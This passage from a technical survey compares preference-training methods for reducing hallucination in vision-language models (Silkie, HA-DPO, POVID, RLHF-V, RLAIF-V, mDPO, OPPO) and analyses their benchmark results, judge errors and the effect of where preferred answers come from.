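In *VLFeedback*, an expanded version of the work, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) also fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat to imitate text written by GPT-4V, without any rejected answers. One of the two resulting models scored 3.30 on MMHal-Bench, well above Silkie. Both models got worse on MME cognition and on tests of mathematical and college-level reasoning, where Silkie improved. Silkie did not reduce hallucination the most, so the case for it rests on improving everything a little.

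The same paper reports MME perception scores for the released versions of three more specialised systems. LLaVA-RLHF scored 1203.3 against 1315.7 for its base model, POVID 1423.9 against 1510.7, and HA-DPO 1502.6 against 1510.7. The first two losses are large enough to support the group's warning about narrow training data, but HA-DPO's is negligible.

In 2023 the group reported that GPT-4V, as a judge, agreed with people on 83.1% of 100 comparisons. The 2024 paper repeated the check with 200 comparisons and found 76% agreement, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. People therefore disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs, which supports Yu and colleagues' complaint about ranking.

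Some of GPT-4V's errors concern what the training should teach. For one image, it preferred an answer that denied there was a white-framed clock, though all the human annotators could see the clock. It also gave full marks for helpfulness to both this answer and the one that contradicted it. For a photograph of cattle, it preferred a rambling description that wrongly called the picture black and white over a single sentence about a cow and a calf. GPT-4V identified the mistake about the colour but counted the mention of a calf as a worse one.

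This approach is attractive because it is cheap. Li and colleagues put the cost at $0.004 per instruction, or about $330 for all 82,400 in the expanded set. They needed a large set because general performance hardly changed until they used more than a fifth of the data, around 16,000 instructions.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

A judge that chooses between two finished answers can only pick the better one, and both may be wrong. HA-DPO, from November 2023, has GPT-4 write a corrected answer instead. Zhao and colleagues start with 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a dataset that labels an average of 21 objects per image, along with their attributes and relationships. The model being trained describes an image, and GPT-4 checks each sentence against the dataset's annotations for that image and rewrites those it considers false.

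This resembles RLHF-V with GPT-4 in place of the human annotator, but the group found that the preferred answers contained sentences in GPT-4's style, while the rejected ones were entirely in the model's own. DPO can then train the model to imitate GPT-4's style instead of getting the facts right, which is the shallow bias that Yu's group warns about.

To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues have GPT-4 rewrite both descriptions, keeping the errors in the bad one. Three rewrites of each give 6,000 good and 6,000 bad descriptions. GPT-4 also turns the material into questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, which brings the total to about 16,000 pairs.

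The group trained MiniGPT-4 with and without the shared style, then measured the share of four-word sequences in its descriptions that were distinct. A low share means that the model is repeating itself. The share was 98.0% before training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it fell to 90.0% with the shared style and 25.9% without it. The model trained without it eventually repeated the same word or sentence and could no longer answer questions. With $\beta$ at 1, which holds the model closer to its starting point, the share was 95.4% with the shared style and 91.8% without it, so a tighter limit also prevents most of the damage.

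A shared style does not remove every shortcut, because the answers can still differ in length. In the paper's main example, about a group of skiers, the first rewrite of the bad description has 83 words and that of the good one has 38. GPT-4 had rejected the sentences about trees and a blue sky because the notes did not mention them. It cannot see the image, so it treats a missing note as evidence of an error, and the good answer loses details that may well be true. GPT-4 judged 88.3% of about 250 sampled sentences correctly with Visual Genome's notes alone. The 95% accuracy of the group's benchmark depends on further facts that people added by hand.

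The headline result is that MiniGPT-4's POPE accuracy rose from 51.13% to 86.13% when the absent objects were chosen at random. The model answered yes 98.66% of the time before training and 42.20% after. Much of the gain therefore came from training the model to answer no at all, which the question-and-answer pairs may have done by themselves. On the adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 51.26% to 75.66%.

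Models without such a strong habit improved less. Adversarial accuracy rose from 74.50% to 80.70% for InstructBLIP and from 79.76% to 81.46% for LLaVA 1.5. In free descriptions, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell by only two to three points for all three models. HA-DPO training was quick, taking at most two hours on eight GPUs, but it still left hallucinations in 44.4% of MiniGPT-4's sentences, down from 47.3%.

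### Making the rejected answer

POVID reverses the procedure by starting from a good answer and making it worse. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, argue that ranking suits text-only models better than models that describe images. Two essays on an open question can both be acceptable, but a description has to match the picture. If both descriptions are wrong, choosing between them doesn't show the model text that fits the image. The umbrella in LLaVA-RLHF's instructions is an example. Zhou and colleagues accept that RLHF-V's corrections solve this problem and object only to the human labour they require.

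Their preferred answers are 17,000 answers from LLaVA's training data. GPT-4V makes the rejected answers by adding plausible errors to these. It may add an object that often appears in such scenes, change how things are related or alter an attribute such as colour. In one example, the reference answer describes one man standing in a small boat while another rows, and GPT-4V's version has the first man sitting and holding a fishing pole. For reasoning questions, GPT-4V introduces a false step and changes the conclusion if necessary. Most of the text stays the same, so the pairs avoid much of the difference in style that HA-DPO has to remove.

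But GPT-4V selects these errors as plausible, and the model in training may make others. To bring those out, Zhou and colleagues add enough random noise to the image that the model has trouble reading it but a person does not. The model then relies more on which things usually appear together. For example, it may complete "There are a knife and" with "fork" when the picture shows a plate.

The model produces the second rejected answer from the noised image by predicting each token given the preferred answer up to that point. A wrong prediction therefore cannot affect later ones, and the two answers differ mainly where the model depended on a clear image. The model makes new predictions during training, so they reflect its current behavior.

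Training begins with ordinary DPO on the answers that GPT-4V spoiled. A second stage uses both kinds of rejected answer in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\alpha\, s(y_w) - \beta_1\, s(y_{\text{inserted}}) - \beta_2\, s(y_{\text{noise}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the same score as in DPO, and the constants $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each answer. The model computes the last score with the noised image as its input. This directly trains the model not to guess when the image is unclear, and the method relies on this carrying over to clear images.

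The group tested each source of rejected answers on LLaVA 1.5 7B:

| Rejected answers | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> (%) | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> (%) | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.8 | 12.7 | 2.42 |
| Inserted errors | 39.6 | 6.3 | 2.65 |
| Noised image | 50.4 | 9.6 | 2.54 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 2.69 |

Inserted errors helped more than noise, and combining the two worked best. The paper doesn't give the length or recall of the descriptions, so shorter text could account for part of the drop in CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, but probably not all of it, because the share of false mentions also fell by more than half. GPT-4's rating of the model's detailed descriptions on LLaVA-Bench also rose, from 53.4 to 60.1.

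POVID's argument depends on the preferred answers being right. They come from LLaVA's machine-written training data, in which Sun and colleagues had already found errors. When a preferred answer mentions an object that isn't in the image, POVID still trains the model to prefer that answer, and it has no judge to catch the error.

### The designs side by side

The table sets these four methods beside Yu's two.

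| Method | Who judges | Unit judged | Source of the preferred text | Examples | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Whole answer | The model's own answers | 10,000 comparisons | Reward model, then PPO |
| Silkie | GPT-4V | Whole answer, on three scales | Answers from 12 models | 80,000 instructions | DPO |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4, using image notes | Sentence | The model's answers, corrected and restyled by GPT-4 | 16,000 pairs | DPO |
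| POVID | Nobody (reference answers count as correct) | None | LLaVA's existing training answers | 17,000 answers | DPO with two rejected answers |
| RLHF-V | Human annotators | Segment | The model's answers, corrected by people | 1,400 corrections | Dense DPO |
| RLAIF-V | Open models | Single claim | The model's own answers | 4,000 prompts in each of four rounds | DPO |

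## Whether finer feedback explains the gains

The six methods differ in base model, prompts and amount of data as well as in feedback, so a lower hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that one kind of feedback is better. Before preference training, 40.4% of the Object HalBench descriptions from Silkie's base model mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 54.5% for LLaVA 1.5 7B.

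The results also depend on who runs the test. Zhou and colleagues report that POVID cut CHAIR<sub>s</sub> for LLaVA 1.5 7B from 66.8 to 31.8. When Tianyu Yu and colleagues compared systems for RLAIF-V, POVID's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 48.1%, only about six points below the base model's. The two tests are not identical, but scores for the same system differ even on Object HalBench. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) and *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Chengzhi Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also report Object HalBench scores.

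| Response rate (%) | Yu and colleagues (RLAIF-V) | Yang and colleagues | Chengzhi Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| HA-DPO | 39.9 | 54.0 | 53.3 |
| POVID | 48.1 | 50.7 | 36.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 10.5 | 16.0 | 14.7 |

The papers report hallucination rates for the base model that are within about a point of each other, and RLAIF-V has by far the lowest rate in each. HA-DPO has a lower rate than POVID in the first column but a higher one in the other two. Its improvement over the base model is either about 15 points or less than two, depending on the paper. Comparisons that hold the base model and the test fixed are therefore more informative than the headline tables.

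### Whole answers, segments and claims

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with 2,200 human rankings about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF. Training on 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate on MHumanEval to training on all the rankings. But the corrections applied to answers from Muffin, the model in training, while the rankings compared answers from Sun's model, and the prompts also differed. The corrections may have worked better because they were finer, or because they addressed Muffin's own mistakes. Correcting an answer also takes more work than choosing between two, so the number of examples is a poor measure of annotation effort.

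Zhou and colleagues trained the same model, LLaVA 1.5 7B, with the same method, DPO, on each group's data and compared the results with POVID. The last column shows GPT-4's rating of detailed descriptions on LLaVA-Bench.

| Training data | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> (%) | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> (%) | MMHal-Bench score | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 12.7 | 2.42 | 53.4 |
| VLFeedback (Silkie's GPT-4V rankings) | 56.3 | 11.4 | 2.62 | 49.3 |
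| LLaVA-RLHF's human rankings | 54.0 | 9.3 | 2.53 | 43.3 |
| RLHF-V's corrections | 44.6 | 7.9 | 2.59 | 56.1 |
| POVID | 31.8 | 5.4 | 2.69 | 60.1 |

RLHF-V's corrections beat both sets of rankings on CHAIR, although they form the smallest of the three datasets. The rankings also made detailed descriptions worse, while the corrections made them slightly better. On MMHal-Bench's questions, VLFeedback did as well as the corrections. Subject matter could explain this pattern, since RLHF-V's prompts include many requests for detailed descriptions, which CHAIR tests. POVID uses no judgements, yet it came first, so fine-grained judgement can't be the only way to get a good result. However, POVID had an advantage because its preferred answers came from LLaVA's own training data.

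RLAIF-V provides the cleanest test of whether judging individual claims works better than judging whole answers. Yu and colleagues had the same open model score LLaVA 1.5's answers either claim by claim or with one overall score, then trained on the resulting preference pairs. Claim-by-claim scoring raised human agreement with the pairs from 66.7% to 96.7%. On Object HalBench, the share of responses containing hallucinations was 20.6% after training with claim-by-claim scoring and 53.1% with overall scoring, which was hardly better than with no training. AMBER accuracy was 80.5% with claim-by-claim scoring and 73.5% with overall scoring.

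This is strong evidence that splitting answers helps an open model judge them. However, the prompt for the overall score covered helpfulness as well as accuracy, so the two methods did not measure quite the same thing. The agreement figure also counts a pair as correct if people find the preferred answer at least as good as the rejected one, so random labels would score above 50%.

More accurate labels did not produce a lower hallucination rate either. GPT-4V's rankings in VLFeedback reached 92.3% agreement by the same measure, but training on an equal amount of that data gave a response-level hallucination rate of 37.9%. When the weaker OmniLMM checked claims instead, agreement was 90.0% and the hallucination rate was 33.0%. The answers also came from different sources, since a pool of 12 models wrote VLFeedback's and LLaVA 1.5 wrote all those in the other sets.

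Chengzhi Yu and colleagues go back to judging whole answers, but ask only whether an answer contains any hallucination. They object that counting errors can leave false claims in the preferred answer. They judge answers with a classifier built on Qwen2-VL 7B, which takes the image, the question, a reference answer and the model's answer as input. They sample five answers per prompt and keep the prompt only if some answers pass and others fail. They then use the answer least likely to contain a hallucination as the preferred answer and the most likely as the rejected one.

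In the group's comparison on LLaVA 1.5 7B, 12.3% of this method's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object, against 14.7% for RLAIF-V, a difference of about seven descriptions in 300. On MMHal-Bench, 30% of its answers contained a hallucination, against 38% for RLAIF-V. The group also tested removing the filter, which discards prompts with no clean answer, in a version without their other addition, a weighting of examples. This nearly doubled the training data but raised the MMHal-Bench rate from 34% to 65%.

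Judging a whole answer can therefore work about as well as checking each claim, at least when the judge has a reference answer and a simple question to decide. Splitting an answer into claims and providing a reference answer both make the judge's task easier. But the yes/no rule, like response hallucination rates, favours short answers.

Giving extra weight during training to the parts of a response that contain errors has had only small effects. Yang and colleagues weighted each sentence by the severity and type of its errors. Removing these weights raised the share of responses with hallucinations on Object HalBench from 13.0% to 17.0% for their 7B model and from 16.3% to 18.3% for their 13B model. RLHF-V's dense DPO was also only slightly better than plain DPO.

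### Whose words the model learns from

Yu's group argued in RLHF-V that corrections remove shallow bias, because the two answers in a pair differ only where the original was wrong. Its own later experiment complicates that argument. Yu and colleagues took the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset and trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on three kinds of pairs:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Response rate (%) | Mention rate (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
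|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Another model's original | 28.5 | 12.3 | 76.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5's own | LLaVA 1.5's own | 10.1 | 4.7 | 80.1 |
| Human correction | LLaVA 1.5's own | 25.7 | 11.8 | 73.3 |

The human-corrected answers were more accurate than the model's own, yet using them as the preferred answers more than doubled the response rate. Yu and colleagues suspect that this reintroduced shallow patterns into the data. That explanation is plausible for the last row, where the two answers come from different writers and so differ in style. It doesn't explain the first row, where each correction still shares most of its wording with the original. For that row, they point out that the corrections addressed other models' mistakes, not LLaVA 1.5's.

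The experiment therefore does not refute RLHF-V's claim, which was about correcting a model's own answers. Results in that earlier paper had already suggested that corrections of another model's answers help less. When Yu and colleagues applied the RLHF-V data and method to LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with about 26% for Muffin.

Yang and colleagues turn this into a general critique. They call an answer on-policy if the base model gives it more than a very small probability, and they argue that DPO can't learn preferred answers that fall below this threshold. The reason is the penalty for drifting from the base model, which is the KL divergence:

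$$D = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

If the base model gives an answer a probability close to zero, the fraction becomes enormous as soon as the trained model gives it a noticeable one. The penalty then outweighs any reward. In DPO, the same limit appears in the size of the training steps, which is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

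This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer starts with a probability of one in 10<sup>30</sup>, and training multiplies that by 10<sup>12</sup> while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor drops to about 0.06, so learning almost stops, but the preferred answer still has a probability of only one in 10<sup>18</sup>.

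This argument is weakened by the fact that almost any long answer is improbable as a whole. If a model writes 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, the complete answer has a probability of about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, even though the model wrote it. The argument is more convincing for individual tokens, such as a correct number to which the base model assigns a very low probability.

Yang and colleagues also propose a remedy. GPT-4V corrects the model's own answers with as few changes as possible. Before DPO, the group fine-tunes the model on these corrections and on reference answers, which makes both more probable. Their results for LLaVA 1.5 7B allow a comparison of the two steps:

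| Training | Object HalBench, response rate (%) | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER, objects covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 28.0 | 23.2 | 52.8 |
| DPO only | 23.0 | 22.6 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 13.0 | 11.6 | 47.9 |

Plain fine-tuning, without any preference training, halved the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench, much as fine-tuning on VQAv2 produced half of RLHF-V's gain. Plain fine-tuning also slightly increased the share of objects the model mentioned. If fine-tuning and DPO each removed a fixed proportion of the errors, together they would bring the rate to about 11.6% on Object HalBench and 15.1% on AMBER. The actual results were slightly worse on Object HalBench and better on AMBER. This modestly supports the idea that fine-tuning makes DPO itself more effective.

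The group stresses that it needed only 4,800 examples, against 16,000 for RLAIF-V, but it took those examples from RLAIF-V's dataset and used RLAIF-V's preferred answers as its reference answers.

Chengzhi Yu and colleagues tested more directly whether the source of the preferred answers matters. Replacing the model's own preferred answers with reference answers raised the response rate on Object HalBench from 13.7% to 24.3% and the mention rate from 3.5% to 7.2%. The gap is similar to the one in Tianyu Yu's experiment, and the change in mention rate suggests that longer descriptions alone don't explain it.

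Their theoretical argument is weaker than this result. They show that if a hallucinated word was the model's first choice, it remains more probable than the correct alternatives after a training step on text the model didn't generate. But the argument excludes the word that the training example teaches, which is the alternative most likely to overtake the hallucinated one.

Other evidence also shows that models can learn from text they did not write. RLHF-V's corrections lowered CHAIR<sub>s</sub> for LLaVA 1.5 by 22 points in Zhou's comparison, and pairs from OmniLMM reduced hallucination in four other models. Models learned more from their own text in these direct comparisons, but Yu and colleagues found that adding data from HA-DPO and RLHF-V to their self-generated pairs improved results further.

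### What the models leave out

Li and colleagues, who developed Silkie, trained Qwen-VL-Chat separately on RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections and on an equally large sample of their own rankings. The corrections improved the model's MMHal-Bench score but lowered its scores on MM-Vet and the cognition part of MME. The rankings improved its scores on MM-Vet and the perception part of MME, and left MMHal-Bench and MME cognition about the same. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the narrow range of topics in RLHF-V's data.

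The losses did not recur on another model. When Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on RLHF-V's data, its scores rose slightly on two tests of general ability, from 30.5 to 30.9 on MM-Vet and from 63.0 to 63.6 on MMBench. The narrow data may harm some models more than others, or the training settings may explain the difference.

RLHF-V lost some ability compared with Muffin. On LLaVA-Bench, the conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. Yu and colleagues describe its helpfulness as comparable to the base model's, which is fair for the average but leaves out the drop in the two more demanding categories.

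GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects as RLHF-V, which gave it more chances to invent one. This also matters for the claim that RLHF-V resists over-generalization better. The group measured how much more often each model invented common objects in scenes where they are typical, such as a chair in a living room. Averaged over four scenes, the rate rose by 1.7 points for RLHF-V and 5.0 for GPT-4V. However, GPT-4V had the smaller increase in kitchens and streets, and its larger increases in living rooms and bathrooms raised its average above RLHF-V's.

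In tests by Yang and colleagues, RLAIF-V cut the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 34.7% to 16.2% with little loss of detail, as the share of objects covered fell only from 51.6% to 50.4%. Their own method had fewer hallucinations but covered 47.9% of objects. LLaVA-RLHF covered more objects, 53.2%, but 46.6% of its descriptions had a hallucination.

RLAIF-V's caution shows more clearly on yes/no questions. On the adversarial version of POPE, 95.0% of the objects it said were present were actually there, up from 89.1% for the base model. It made fewer false claims but missed more objects, and its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 81.6%.

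Most of the gap between accuracy and usefulness on RefoMB existed before training. Before RLAIF-V training, the 12-billion-parameter model had a trustworthiness win rate of 44.7% and an overall win rate of 18.5% on the development set. After training, the rates were 58.1% and 28.3%.

### Preferences that ignore the image

All of these methods except POVID compare different answers about the same image. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, argue that this lets a model learn which text people prefer without learning to rely on the picture. mDPO (2024) adds pairs with the same answer but different images, which train the model to give a correct answer a higher probability with the original image than with a damaged one. Yang and colleagues use a similar step, hiding 30% of the pixels. Without it, their 7B model's mention rate rose from 4.3% to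 9.9%, and the share of AMBER descriptions in which the model got stuck repeating text rose from 0.6% to 15.7%.

Deng and colleagues accept the aim but find a flaw in the mathematics. With two images, $m$ and $m'$, the term $Z$ no longer cancels as it does in ordinary DPO, and the correct loss for an answer $y$ would be

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\,s(y|m) - s(y|m')\,] + \beta \log \frac{Z(m,x)}{Z(m',x)}\Big)\Big]$$

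Existing methods leave out the last term, which is impractical to compute and differs between examples. POVID's second stage has the same problem because it scores one answer with a clean image and another with a noisy one. Deng and colleagues show the model both images together and tell it which one to answer about, so that $Z$ cancels again. They make the second image by editing one detail of the original, because if the two also differed in style, the model could tell them apart without checking that detail. They report the best overall results on five benchmarks.

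Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, argue that models often locate the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. When they enlarged the regions to which LLaVA 1.5 gave the most weight, its score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, rose from 49.3 to 58.1, and its POPE accuracy rose from 85.3% to 87.5%. They conclude that the model had the evidence but underused it. But enlarging a region also makes small details easier to see, and the larger gain came on TextVQA, where this should help most. Their training method, OPPO, trains the model to be more confident in a correct answer as the relevant part of the image becomes clearer.

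The mDPO and OPPO results do not show that preferences must involve the image. Among models based on LLaVA 1.5, the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination was 35.7% for mDPO and 28.9% for OPPO, but 13.7% for RLAIF-V, which compares only text. OPPO did better than RLAIF-V on AMBER, where it covered more objects (59.3% against 50.3%) and slightly fewer of its descriptions contained a hallucination (14.9% against 16.5%).

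Every method in the comparison had a smaller effect on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model. The response rate was 40.7% before preference training, 38.5% after plain DPO, 39.2% after mDPO and 35.8% after OPPO. Zou and colleagues did not train this model with RLAIF-V, so the comparison does not show whether fresh, self-generated answers would have helped it more.
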